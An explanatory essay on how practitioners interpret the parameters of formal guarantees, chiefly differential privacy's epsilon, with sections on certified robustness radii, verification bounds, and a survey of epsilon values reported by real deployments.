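# Formal safety guarantees whose parameters practitioners cannot interpret

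## What is a formal guarantee, and when is its parameter understood?

A formal guarantee is a proved mathematical statement that a system has some property, provided that certain assumptions hold and certain numbers take stated values. Engineers use such guarantees where testing leaves too much uncertainty. A statistical office can publish tables with a proved limit on how much they reveal about any one person. A developer can prove that an image classifier's output stays the same when someone alters a picture slightly, or that a program does not crash on any input below a certain size. The numbers in these statements, called parameters, set how strong the guarantee is or what range of cases it covers.

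Specialists write the proofs, but most of the people who act on them are not specialists. Managers buy software partly because it carries a guarantee, officials choose the value of a parameter, and members of the public decide whether to share their data. No proof can establish whether a guarantee changes what these people do if they cannot say what its parameter means. The mathematics still has to come first, because what counts as understanding a parameter depends on its role in the theorem.

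### Property, assumptions, parameters

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) breaks this claim into its parts. The property is that a program ends normally, with no memory errors and no failed internal checks. The parameter is the limit on input size, and the proof covers every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The assumptions are that the formal models of the processor and the operating system match the real ones, that the proof checker is sound, and that the theorem captures what "correct" ought to mean for the library.

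Lim and colleagues' criticism concerns the last of these. Each theorem is about a fuzz harness, a short program that developers wrote to feed a library random data. They give an example library whose harness opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it. The proof holds for every input up to the 64-megabyte limit. But a client that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream, which the library's rules allow, reads 16 bytes past the end of the data. Nobody could have guessed this from the limit, and raising it would not have helped.

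The same questions come up in cryptographic software. According to *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), a reviewer of finished proofs must still ask whether the formal specification is the right one, whether the proved properties are the right ones for the code, and what the proofs assume. The project's proofs don't cover side channels, such as computation times that reveal secrets.

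A guarantee can also pass all of these checks and still be of very little use because its parameter is weak. A valid proof that a program never crashes on inputs of at most one byte is an obvious example, but the weakness is much easier to miss with the parameters discussed below.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output of an analysis. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a coffee stand that publishes how many pumpkin spice lattes it sold in October. Under differential privacy, the stand should be about as likely to publish any given total whether or not your purchases are in the records. Analysts usually achieve this by adding random noise to the result.

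Write M for the randomised analysis, and D and D′ for two datasets that differ only in one person's data. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, is the main parameter, and smaller values mean more privacy. If both ε and δ are zero, the two probabilities must be equal, and the output carries no information about anyone. The permitted factor, e^ε, grows very fast as ε increases, reaching about 485 million at ε = 20. The inequality still holds at such large values, but it may no longer give the protection people take it to stand for. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) goes further and argues that the guarantees themselves "do not hold" for large ε. Near and Darais are more cautious, saying that large values may give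 no meaningful privacy but that much depends on the situation.

The guarantee covers only what others can learn because your data were included. If the stand's figures show that most people named Joe like these lattes, a stranger can guess that any Joe likes them, including one who has never bought coffee there.

Delta (δ) is a small additive slack, and if it is too large, it can defeat the rest of the guarantee. Near and Darais point out that an analysis that picks one of n people at random and publishes their full record can still satisfy the definition if δ is larger than 1/n. Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, put the threshold at 1/n itself. With a thousand people and δ = 0.001, then, the analysis may expose somebody every time it runs, even with ε at zero, so practitioners usually report ε for a δ far below 1/n.

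A guarantee also depends on its unit of privacy, which is what ε protects: a person, a device, a day of use or a single event. Near and Darais imagine a customer who bought 610 of the 632 lattes. If the unit is one purchase, the guarantee hides whether this customer bought one latte more or fewer, but an observer who knows everyone else's purchases may still be able to tell a very heavy buyer from an occasional one. If the unit is a person, the guarantee hides that difference too. Similarly, a taxi dataset that protects single trips can reveal where a regular passenger lives. Near and Darais consider the unit in many ways more important than ε, yet it gets much less attention. For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 experts on differential privacy, seven of whom raised the unit as something discussions neglect. One said that companies claim user-level privacy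 when they mean device-level.

Finally, the risks add up over repeated use, which is called composition. Ten analyses of the same data, each at ε = 0.1, have a combined ε of at most 1. As Sarwate and colleagues explain, k analyses that each satisfy (ε, δ) together satisfy (kε, kδ), and finer accounting can often give a smaller total. Knowing the epsilon of one release is therefore not enough to know the combined epsilon of a year's releases.

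### Certified radius

A certified radius is the distance from an input within which a classifier's answer provably does not change. For a classifier f and an input x, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting A-Round Guarantees*, define it as a number R > 0 such that, for every x′,

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ R ⇒ f(x′) = f(x)

If a car's camera system labels a photograph "stop sign" with a guaranteed radius of R, changing the photograph's pixels by a total of R or less will not change the label. This total is usually the straight-line distance between the original and altered photographs, each treated as a list of numbers.

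The radius does not indicate whether the model's answer is right. As *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) notes, a certificate for an input that the model gets confidently wrong guarantees only that the model stays confidently wrong for nearby inputs. A radius can also be too small to matter. In an ordinary digital image, each colour value changes in steps of 1/255 of its range, so a radius below about 0.004 of that range covers no other image.

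Many certificates also assume exact arithmetic with real numbers, an assumption that can fail because computers round. Jin and colleagues searched for altered inputs that lay inside the computed radius and still changed the answer, which in theory should not exist. Under the more lenient of their two tests, in which the distance itself may contain rounding errors, they succeeded more than half the time on random linear classifiers and up to 15% of the time on a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They still succeeded under the stricter test, but less often.

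### Verification bound

A verification bound is the limit up to which a proof about a program holds. In the simplest case, the program is proved to meet its specification, the formal statement of the property to be proved, for every input x with size(x) ≤ B, where B is the bound. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, just as showing that a bridge carries any lorry of up to ten tonnes doesn't show that it can carry one of eleven. The limit may also apply to the number of times a loop runs, elapsed time, or a region of possible inputs.

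The value of B can determine whether the theorem is useful. Lim and colleagues mention that the project with the 64-megabyte limit found defects that appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes. With a one-megabyte limit, those defects would not have prevented a proof.

### Three levels of understanding

"Understanding epsilon" can mean at least three things, and people who have one of them may well lack the others.

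The least demanding kind of understanding is knowing which direction is safer. A smaller epsilon is safer, as is a larger radius or verification bound. But even this knowledge can mislead a reader who compares only epsilon. Near and Darais take a single guarantee, stated in a variant of differential privacy with its own parameter, and convert it into the (ε, δ) form twice. One conversion gives ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻², and the other gives ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A reader who looks only at epsilon will prefer the first, although both describe the same protection.

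Understanding a parameter also requires consequence, the ability to say what could happen at a given value. In the method of *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026), the practitioner first decides what odds of learning a sensitive fact an adversary may have after seeing the results, then converts those odds into an epsilon. The usual explanation of epsilon compares two worlds, one with your data and one without. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) calls this one of the most effective ways to think about epsilon, but finds that it does not give particular values a concrete interpretation.

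The hardest is adequacy, which means judging whether a value is good enough for a purpose. This takes knowledge that is not in the theorem, such as how sensitive the data are, who might attack, and what the results are for. Specialists disagree here too. The experts suggested thresholds for epsilon to Dibia and colleagues that ranged from 0.001 to 20. One regarded anything above 10 as basically no privacy, while another thought that up to 20 might be acceptable for complex data.

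The parameters of the three guarantees are not equally easy to understand. Without any training, the manager of a web service that accepts uploads of up to 20 megabytes can compare that limit with a proof that covers uploads of up to 64. The distance between two lists of pixel values has no such everyday equivalent, and epsilon, the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, is even harder to relate to everyday experience. But a parameter that is easy to understand can also mislead. After comparing the limits, the manager may think no more checking is needed, even though the fault is in a second read that the theorem does not cover.

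It is also disputed whether users need to reach adequacy themselves. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) compares epsilon with a classifier's accuracy. Most people could not work out the minimum accuracy a task requires, and experts often do it for them, yet nobody proposes abandoning accuracy as a measure. If the comparison holds, the question becomes who has to understand epsilon, and how well.

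### Who handles the number, and what they might do differently

Some people set the value, such as the engineer who fixes epsilon, the researcher who trains a classifier to reach a certain radius, or the person who writes the theorem to be proved. Deployers and buyers put the system into use, often relying on someone else's claims about it. NIST's March 2025 announcement of the final guidelines gave the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. No epsilon above zero can support that promise. Analysts work with the protected results, and those who run their own queries have to divide a privacy budget among the queries. Data subjects are the people whose data the system uses, and they rarely choose anything except whether to take part. One organisation can hold several of these roles.

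What a group needs to know can differ from what it can understand. Of the ten experts who told Dibia and colleagues their views on epsilon and the general public, eight thought it was important for the public to see epsilon. Several of the experts also considered it too technical for that audience.

If understanding matters, it should show in behaviour of one of these kinds:

- The value chosen. Someone who can work out consequences may pick a different epsilon, or ask for a larger radius, than someone who copies a figure from an earlier project.
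- Adoption. *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* says that the difficulty of choosing a meaningful epsilon has often held back the use of differential privacy.
- Disclosure. Organisations can publish all of their parameters, some of them, or only the fact that a guarantee exists. Dibia and colleagues found that many deployments do not fully disclose theirs.
- Other precautions, kept or dropped. A theft of the raw data makes any differential privacy guarantee for them worthless, so a firm that relaxes its access controls because its statistics are "private" may end up worse off. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) warns of a similar false sense of security about certified classifiers.
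- Willingness to share data. This could move either way, since a person who understands a weak guarantee has good reason to share less.

People who change their behaviour in response to a guarantee may be responding to the number, or only to the label "differentially private", "certified" or "verified". To tell which, a researcher has to vary the number while keeping the label the same. A buyer who treats ε = 1 and ε = 10 alike is responding to the label. That may be sensible if someone competent has vetted the value, but then the protection depends on the vetting, and the buyer would have acted the same way if no one had vetted the value.

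## What does a value of epsilon mean?

Epsilon caps the ratio between two probabilities. Someone deciding whether to share medical records has little use for that ratio and would rather know how much an outsider could learn from the published results. The definition gives a worst-case answer, but only after someone guesses what the outsider already knew.

### How far an attacker's belief can move

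The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, blogging as Ted in *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, imagines an attacker who knows every record in a dataset except one and wants to find out whether a particular person, say Ann, is in it. Only two datasets fit what this attacker knows: D₁, which includes Ann's record, and D₀, which doesn't. Let p be the attacker's belief, before seeing any results, that the real dataset is D₁. Bayes' rule then gives the belief after seeing an output O:

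Pr[D₁ | O] = p · Pr[O | D₁] / (p · Pr[O | D₁] + (1 − p) · Pr[O | D₀])

Dividing the top and bottom by Pr[O | D₀] leaves the two probabilities only as a ratio, Pr[O | D₁] / Pr[O | D₀]. If δ is zero, differential privacy caps this ratio at e^ε. The updated belief rises with the ratio, so it is highest when the ratio equals e^ε:

posterior ≤ e^ε · p / (1 − p + e^ε · p)

Statisticians call p the prior and the updated belief the posterior. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, since seeing the output multiplies the attacker's odds by at most e^ε.

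| ε | Highest posterior from a prior of 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% |
| 2 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% |
| 4 | 36% | 86% | 98% |
| 7 | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Raising ε from 1 to 4 multiplies the permitted odds by about 20, far more than the fourfold increase in ε. At ε = 7, an attacker who began with a faint suspicion may end up nearly certain.

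These are upper limits, and a given output may raise the belief much less, or lower it. At ε = 1, a 10% suspicion can fall to about 4%. But some simple methods reach the upper limit. In randomised response, a survey technique from the 1960s, each person secretly flips a coin before answering a yes-or-no question about, say, drug use. On heads they tell the truth, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. A drug user then answers "yes" 75% of the time and a non-user 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Anyone who thought a respondent 50% likely to use drugs should, after a "yes", think it 75% likely, which is the maximum the formula allows.

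The definition covers pairs of datasets that differ in one person's data, including datasets that nobody has ever collected. There are two conventions for what "differ" means. Under the first, one dataset lacks Ann's record, while under the second, both datasets include her record but its contents differ. Kazan and Reiter (2023) point out in *Prior-itizing Privacy* that a method's ε may be twice as large under the second convention as under the first. This matters if the attacker already knows that Ann took part and wants her answers. A reported ε of 1 may then have to count as 2, which raises the ceiling for a 10% prior from 23% to 45%.

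### Why the number is not enough

A single release can have several correct epsilons, depending on the unit of privacy. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* describes a hypothetical model trained on hospital records to predict how long patients will stay. Its ε is 21 for all of a person's data, 7 for one hospital visit and 2 for one diagnosis. Three quarters of the patients made only one visit, so 7 applies to them. The figure for a person was originally 42, but the developers halved it by doing the privacy accounting more carefully, without changing the model.

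Epsilon also depends on where it is measured. In federated learning, people keep their data on their own devices and send only noisy updates to a central server. Epsilon can be computed for what each person sends, or for the models the server releases after combining everyone's updates. According to Cyffers, with n participants the second figure is smaller by a factor of about √n. With 10,000 participants, it is about a hundred times smaller for the same amount of noise, but it applies only to people who trust the server with their individual updates.

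When δ is positive, a few improbable outputs may exceed the ceiling in the table. Different deltas can also reverse a comparison of two epsilons. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise, where ε = 8 with δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than ε = 6 with δ = 10⁻⁵. Since δ usually depends on the size of the dataset, anyone who compares only epsilons across datasets may misjudge which guarantee is more private.

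The meaning of ε also depends on the mechanism, the particular way of adding noise. Gomez and colleagues studied an image classifier trained with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Suppose an attacker tries to identify the images that were in the training data and accepts wrongly flagging 10% of those that weren't. Analysis of the actual training procedure shows that the attacker can correctly flag at most 61% of the training images. Someone who knows only ε and δ cannot rule out 99.95%. The classifier is therefore a good deal safer than the nearly worthless guarantee that can be derived from the two parameters alone.

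### Thirty days at ε = 4

A modest-looking epsilon is most misleading under composition. Suppose an app asks its users the same sensitive yes-or-no question every day and applies randomised response with ε = 4 each time. After the first day, an attacker who began with a 10% suspicion can reach 86%. After two days, the combined ε is 8 and the limit rises to 99.7%. Over 30 days the epsilons add up to 120, and e^120 is roughly 10⁵², so the formula no longer sets any practical limit.

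Here, the total ε of 120 describes a privacy loss that often occurs, although for some mechanisms it would be an artefact of worst-case accounting. At ε = 4, randomised response returns the true answer about 98% of the time, so there is a 58% chance that all 30 of a user's answers are true. Whenever that happens, the attacker's odds grow by the full factor of e^120.

If the app's maker used Gaussian noise instead, with ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ each day, better accounting would give a monthly ε between 33 and 34 at the same δ. That is far below 120 but still much too high to provide a useful guarantee. The maker could still truthfully describe the app as having an ε of 4, as long as the unit is a day of use. Cyffers cites Apple's first deployment, which gave each person a new privacy budget every day, as a real example.

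### Epsilon as money

Researchers have tried for years to translate epsilon into something people already reason about, and an early choice was money. Hsu, Gaboardi and colleagues (2014), in *Differential Privacy*, consider someone deciding whether to join a study that will go ahead anyway. If this person stays out, their expected cost from privacy-related harm is E, the sum of each possible harm's cost multiplied by its probability. Joining makes each harm at most e^ε times as likely, so the expected cost rises by at most (e^ε − 1)E, and a rational participant should ask for that much in compensation.

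The researcher needs accurate results on a limited budget. In one of Hsu and colleagues' examples, a study has $30,000 to estimate a proportion to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. About 20,000 participants and an ε of 0.0083 are enough, provided E is no more than about $182. Smokers who see a 20% chance of a $1,274 rise in their insurance premium even if they don't take part have an E of about $255, so the study isn't feasible. For anonymous users of a social network, exposure might do $100,000 worth of harm, but the chance of it is one in 100,000, so their E is only $1 and the study is feasible.

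This method accounts for harm and accuracy, which ε alone does not, and it produces very different values of ε for different studies. In a larger study answering 10,000 questions about the same social network, ε is 1.5 and each participant gets $3.50. One weakness is that a dissident may not regard $3.50 as fair payment for a greater chance of exposure, however small. The method requires that people weigh risks by expected cost and can estimate E. Analysts can use it without knowing who the attacker is, but it assumes that the attacker learns about a person's participation only through the published output.

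*Differential privacy*, a primer for non-technical readers (Wood, Altman and colleagues, 2018), makes a similar calculation using life insurance. Gertrude, who is 65, has a $100,000 policy and is thinking of joining a medical study. If the study ran without her data, its results would lead her insurer to estimate her chance of dying in the next year at 2% and charge her an annual premium of $2,000. At ε = 0.01, joining can raise that estimate to at most about 2.02%, which would add at most $20 to her premium.

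This example is appealing partly because its epsilon is very small. If the insurer could read Gertrude's own test results, it would put her risk of death at 50%. At ε = 1, the formula allows the insurer's estimate to reach about 5.3%, which still gives her real protection. At ε = 4, it allows 53%, which protects her no better than giving the insurer her test results. Gertrude also can't know the 2% baseline in advance, since it depends on what researchers find in everyone else's data. She can only try several possible baselines and decide whether she could accept each result.

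### Epsilon as a limit on belief

An agency can also start with the risk it will tolerate and calculate the largest epsilon that keeps the risk within that limit, as Pathiraja and Reiter do. Kazan and Reiter let the tolerated risk vary with the prior. An agency might accept a tenfold increase from a prior of 0.1%, since the attacker's probability would still be only 1%, but refuse an increase of more than a fifth from a prior of 40%. A single limit on the ratio for all priors would force the agency to choose a needlessly small epsilon.

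Their example is a healthcare provider that wants to publish counts of COVID-19 cases by demographic group. Three levels of tolerance lead to epsilons of 0.51, 1.30 and 2.04. The provider publishes the exact count 25% of the time at the strictest level and 77% of the time at the most lenient. It can choose epsilon without looking at the confidential data, so the choice itself leaks nothing. The method does assume that people's records are independent in the attacker's model, which doesn't fit very well when two people live together and infect each other.

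Zhu and Castro Fernandez (2023), in *Within-Dataset Disclosure Risk for Differential Privacy*, think epsilon is hard to interpret because the guarantee covers everyone who could appear in any possible dataset, whereas the person choosing epsilon usually wants to protect the people in one particular dataset. They therefore give each of those people a relative risk score. For a query answered with Laplace noise, a common choice, the score is how much the true answer would change without that person, plus a noise term that grows as epsilon shrinks.

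In a payroll total that caps each salary at $200,000, a director on $200,000 has a score 5.5 times that of an employee on $20,000 at ε = 10. The ratio falls to 1.8 at ε = 1, and at ε = 0.1 the two scores are almost equal because the noise is much larger than either salary. In a study with 56 participants, those who saw such scores chose epsilon more consistently than those who did not. But consistent choices are not necessarily good ones, and the scores only rank people. The scores also depend on the confidential data, so an organisation that uses them to choose epsilon has to keep both the scores and the epsilon secret, or use some extra privacy budget to release the epsilon.

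Ashena, Dell'Aglio and Bernstein (2021) consider a weaker attacker in *Understanding ε for Differential Privacy in Differencing Attack Scenarios*. In their example, an internet television company has only one English-speaking woman among its Austrian viewers. An employee who knows her wants to find out whether she watches a conservative news channel. The employee asks for two counts of the channel's female viewers, one including her and one excluding her, and subtracts one from the other. This attacker needs only enough background knowledge to write the two queries. If the two counts share a total ε of 4 and the noise is Laplace, a guess based on the difference is right about 72% of the time, compared with the general upper bound of 98% for a 50% prior.

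The lower figure is more acceptable, but it applies only to this attack. Ashena and colleagues also found that epsilons set by some earlier methods, which assumed much better-informed attackers, did not seem to protect adequately against their attacker. Assuming a stronger attacker evidently doesn't guarantee a cautious epsilon, because the choice also depends on how much success one is willing to allow the attacker.

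### Epsilon as an attacker's error rates

Someone guessing who is in a dataset can make two kinds of mistake, flagging a person who isn't in it (a false positive) or missing one who is. Differential privacy guarantees that

true positive rate ≤ e^ε · false positive rate + δ

This restatement has the considerable advantage of not requiring a prior, since no one can know what an unknown attacker believes. It still assumes that the attacker knows all the other records.

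People often combine an attack's true and false positive rates into a single "advantage", the first minus the second. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) warns against using this number to choose the amount of noise. A system that publishes 5% of its records in full gives an attacker an advantage of only 0.05, yet the people in that 5% have no privacy left. The paper recommends fixing the two error rates separately, then finding the smallest amount of noise that enforces them, without using epsilon. For the same level of risk, this required as little as half the noise of the usual calibration through epsilon, and in one test with the language model GPT-2 it raised accuracy by 18 percentage points.

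Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, extended this to attackers who want to single somebody out, infer a sensitive fact or reconstruct a whole record. The curve that relates the two error rates also limits the success of all these attacks. The user supplies the attacker's chance of success without the published output and reads off the highest possible chance with it. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) also derives limits from the privacy parameters and this starting chance. The limits therefore depend on a prior again, this time in the form of the attack's difficulty. They apply to average success rates, whereas the belief formula covers even the most revealing single output.

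Gaussian differential privacy replaces ε and δ with one parameter, μ (mu). Its guarantee is defined using two bell curves, both with standard deviation 1, one centred on 0 and the other on μ. An attacker sees a single number drawn from one of the curves and has to say which curve it came from. Under μ-Gaussian differential privacy, telling whether Ann's data are in the dataset is at least that hard. With μ = 1, an attack that would succeed once in 10,000 tries without the output can succeed at most 33 times in 10,000 with it. A 1% chance can grow to at most 9%, and a 50% chance to at most 84%.

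Composition is also simpler because the squares of the μ values add up, so k equal releases multiply μ by √k. In the app example with Gaussian noise, ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ each day correspond to a daily μ of 0.92, which grows to about 5 over 30 days. An attacker who accepts a 1% false positive rate can detect at most 8% of the people in the data after one day, and more than 99% after thirty.

Gomez and colleagues want organisations to report μ wherever it fits, as it does for much of machine learning. If a vendor discloses only that ε is 4 and δ is 10⁻⁵, a buyer cannot convert these into a μ, because some mechanisms with those parameters have no finite μ. The buyer also needs to know that the noise was Gaussian or close to it.

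In *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy*, Kulynych and Honkela (2026) start from values of ε and find the μ that gives an attacker the same success. The result depends on how success is measured. For ε = 1, the matching μ ranges from 0.22 to 0.40 across their measures of an attacker's precision and of the ratio between the two rates. They recommend dividing ε by 5 as a cautious rule, or by 3 where improbable events don't matter. They use ε because guidelines for it already exist. This makes μ a more accurate way to record a guarantee, but it doesn't help anyone who didn't already know which ε to accept.

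The table below shows two values of epsilon under several of these restatements. Every row except the one on Gaussian noise assumes that δ is zero.

| Restatement | ε = 1 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest belief, from a prior of 10% | 23% | 86% |
| Highest added cost, if staying out has an expected cost of $10 | $17 | $536 |
| Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives, any mechanism | 2.7% | 55% |
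| The same, with Gaussian noise and δ = 10⁻⁵ | 2.0% | 8% |
| Correct guesses from subtracting two noisy counts, where chance gives 50% | 56% | 72% |

Every row describes a fairly limited risk at ε = 1. At ε = 4, the danger is serious or tolerable depending on the row, and the value of ε does not determine which row applies.

### Is the parameter to blame?

Cyffers argues that complaints about epsilon unfairly single out differential privacy, because any rigorous method would run into the same difficulties. Privacy risk is a matter of probabilities, which people are bad at estimating, especially when datasets record many facts about each person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed, for example, that ZIP code, birth date and sex were enough to uniquely identify 87% of respondents to the 1990 US census, which few people would have guessed. Whether a disclosure counts as a violation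 also depends on who receives the information and on what terms, and no single metric can capture that.

Another part of the argument is that decision-makers who hear that nobody knows how to set epsilon may turn to methods that look simpler and protect less, such as k-anonymity, which alters a table until each person shares their identifying details with at least k − 1 others. A value such as k = 20 is easy to understand as a fact about the table, but it gives little idea of the risk. Applying the method twice to the same data can single people out again, and Ted notes that raising k from 20 to 30 won't stop an attack that subtracts one result from another. The record of broken anonymisation already seems to support Cyffers on this point.

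Hsu and colleagues attribute the problem more to the parameter itself. They think epsilon is hard to think about because it reduces a complicated situation, including the opposed interests of researchers and participants, to one number. Cyffers could agree and reply that the situation would be just as complicated without epsilon. The restatements mostly support that reply, because each requires the user to supply something that no theorem can, such as a prior, an expected cost or a tolerable error rate.

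The results on Gaussian noise are harder to reconcile with the view that the whole difficulty lies in estimating risk in context. If that were so, restating the guarantee for a given classifier should change nothing. But Gomez and colleagues' limit on the same attack against the same classifier is 61% when calculated from the full analysis and 99.95% when calculated from ε and δ. The gap comes entirely from what the two parameters leave out. Cyffers recommends using alternatives to ε and δ internally but still reporting ε and δ, on the grounds that only the order of magnitude of ε matters and a slightly loose conversion does no harm. That may be right for ranking algorithms, but it is plainly wrong for a hospital deciding whether to release the classifier.

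One of Cyffers's examples also proves less than it seems to. It extends randomised response from two answers to 3,790, the number of available emoji. For the true emoji to be reported 75% of the time, as the true answer is in the coin-flip survey, ε has to be about 9.3 instead of 1.1. Cyffers concludes that a large epsilon can offer meaningful protection when there are many possible outputs. But if all answers are equally likely beforehand, an attacker's confidence in the reported answer rises from 50% to 75% in the survey, and from one in 3,790 to 75% with the emoji. The attacker learns far more in the second case, which the larger epsilon correctly reflects. Whether that matters depends on what the emoji reveals, so Cyffers's point about context still holds.

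Experts also interpret a classifier's accuracy on everyone else's behalf, but if a firm overestimates that accuracy, it will usually find out because the mistakes turn up. It may never find out that it set epsilon too high, since a successful attacker has no reason to announce the attack. Experts can test the system by attacking it, and Ted reports that differential privacy holds up surprisingly well in such tests even at large epsilons, for reasons researchers don't fully understand. But failed attacks can't establish an upper limit on the risk, because someone may later find a better attack. At ε = 7, the proved limit on the risk is close to certainty, while the best known attack may achieve very little. The experts who choose epsilon therefore have to guess within a wide range, with little experience from which to correct their guesses.

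## Which epsilon values are reported, and why were they chosen?

Organisations that use differential privacy have to choose an epsilon even though specialists have not agreed on a good one, and some publish their choice. Khavkin and Toch (2025) collected these published values and the organisations' stated reasons for them in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*.

### Medians and reasons

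Their search of Google Scholar, the ACM Digital Library and various blogs turned up 307 documents. They discarded duplicates, papers on other subjects and documents with too little detail, which left 140. Only 42 of these describe systems in use, although the abstract can give the impression that all 140 do. Companies run 32 of those systems, and governments or non-profits run the other 10. The remaining documents are 81 academic papers that apply differential privacy and 17 pieces of background reading.

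The median epsilon was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 in the academic papers. If δ were zero, an attacker's 10% suspicion could rise to 11% at the academic median, 62% at the company median and 97% at the median for governments and non-profits. Values vary widely around these medians. Khavkin and Toch give 0.5 to 10 as the recent range for companies, but they also list 0.2 for a Microsoft dataset on broadband coverage and 34.9 for a LinkedIn service.

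They also sorted the documents by the reason given for the choice:

| Reason for the value | Companies (32) | Governments and non-profits (10) | Academic papers (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None given | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| Unsupported assertion | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Common practice in the field | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Balance struck between privacy and accuracy | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Target fixed in advance | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Policy, law or ethics | 4 | 3 | 0 |

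A quarter of the commercial deployments and 59% of the academic papers had no stated reason for their choice of ε. This may not matter much in a paper that only compares algorithms, since any value will do if all the algorithms use it. But Khavkin and Toch warn that such a value can end up in a real system when engineers apply the research. The unsupported assertions are hardly better than giving no reason. One paper reads, "From the definition a choice of ε ≤ 1 seems reasonable", although the definition doesn't favour any value.

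The targets fixed in advance that Khavkin and Toch quote are all for accuracy. Google's Environmental Insights Explorer, which publishes statistics on how people travel around cities, needed an average error of about 3%. Recurve, a company that analyses energy use, wanted an error of 1%. In cases like these, the accuracy target determines epsilon. Someone can choose epsilon this way knowing only that smaller values are safer, and none of the reasons quoted in the survey includes a calculation of what an attacker could learn at the chosen value.

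Khavkin and Toch also followed a few systems from research into use. Microsoft's researchers tested a method for suggesting email replies at epsilons from 0.5 to 4, with 3 as their main setting, and the company then deployed it at 4. Although they are specialists, Khavkin and Toch make the easy mistake of calling this a 33% weakening of the guarantee. Epsilon rose by a third, but the factor by which an attacker's odds can grow rose from 20 to 55.

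### The same number, different promises

Most of the deployments in the next table also appear in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, a running record on Desfontaines's blog. In every row, δ is 10⁻⁵ or less.

| Deployment | ε | What the value covers |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, popular emoji | 4 | One user for one day |
| Microsoft, suggested replies | 4 | One user for six months |
| Google Trends | 2 | One user's contribution to one search query |
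| LinkedIn, audience statistics | 0.15 | One user, for a single question from an analyst |
| LinkedIn, audience statistics | 34.9 | One user, for a month of questions from one analyst |
| Wikipedia, page views | 0.72 | One user for one day |
| Israel's Ministry of Health, births in 2014 | 9.98 | One birth |
| Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration, human trafficking | 12 | One victim |

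Apple and Microsoft both report an epsilon of 4. Microsoft's is a policy cap on what its machine learning may reveal about any contributing user over six months. Apple's privacy budget resets daily, so for someone who contributes every day, simple addition gives about 730 over the same period. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Apple, because its phones add the noise before sending anything, which protects users from Apple itself. Desfontaines notes that Apple also removes identifiers and shuffles the reports, which would presumably lower the figure for outside attackers. Even so, a buyer cannot tell from the shared 4 which company promises more privacy.

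LinkedIn's two epsilon values describe the same service. The value for a single answer is 0.15, which means that one answer can raise an analyst's odds by up to 16%. Over a month of answers, the value is 34.9, and the odds can rise by a factor of more than a quadrillion. A press release could truthfully cite either value. The monthly limit applies to each analyst separately, so a user's total privacy loss over the month can exceed 34.9.

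The medians mix all these kinds of values. Khavkin and Toch converted continuing deployments to daily values where they could, but left one-off releases, such as census tables, unchanged. The companies' 2.7 is therefore largely a daily rate, while the governments' 5.8 is largely a total. If daily values are simply added, a company that uses an epsilon of 2.7 a day on the same person's data passes 5.8 on the third day. We therefore can't tell from the medians which sector protects people better. The academic median of 0.1 is no easier to compare, since most of those papers study small datasets that don't change. Local systems, in which each person's device adds its own noise, had significantly higher epsilons than central ones, so a higher epsilon can reflect a system's design rather than less caution.

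Two careful readers can record different epsilon values for the same deployment. For Apple's collection of newly typed words, Khavkin and Toch list 8, which is the figure for one typing event. Desfontaines lists 16, because a phone may send two such events a day. For LinkedIn's report on which companies are hiring, Khavkin and Toch list 4.8. Desfontaines lists 14.4, because each monthly edition covers three months of data, so one person's change of job is counted in three editions.

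There are three candidate epsilons for the smart-meter data that Recurve prepared for the energy company OhmConnect. Recurve used a random sample of about 12% of the records, which strengthens the guarantee because any given customer is probably not in the sample. In its paper, Recurve multiplied the original ε of 6.8 by the sampling fraction and got 0.843. Desfontaines points out that this formula is wrong and that the correct one gives 4.72. If the sampling was not random in the way the theorem requires, the value is 6.8, which is also the figure in Khavkin and Toch's list. Ignoring δ, a 10% suspicion about a customer could grow to roughly 20% under the published value and 93% under the corrected one, a difference that a customer who read only the paper could not have noticed.

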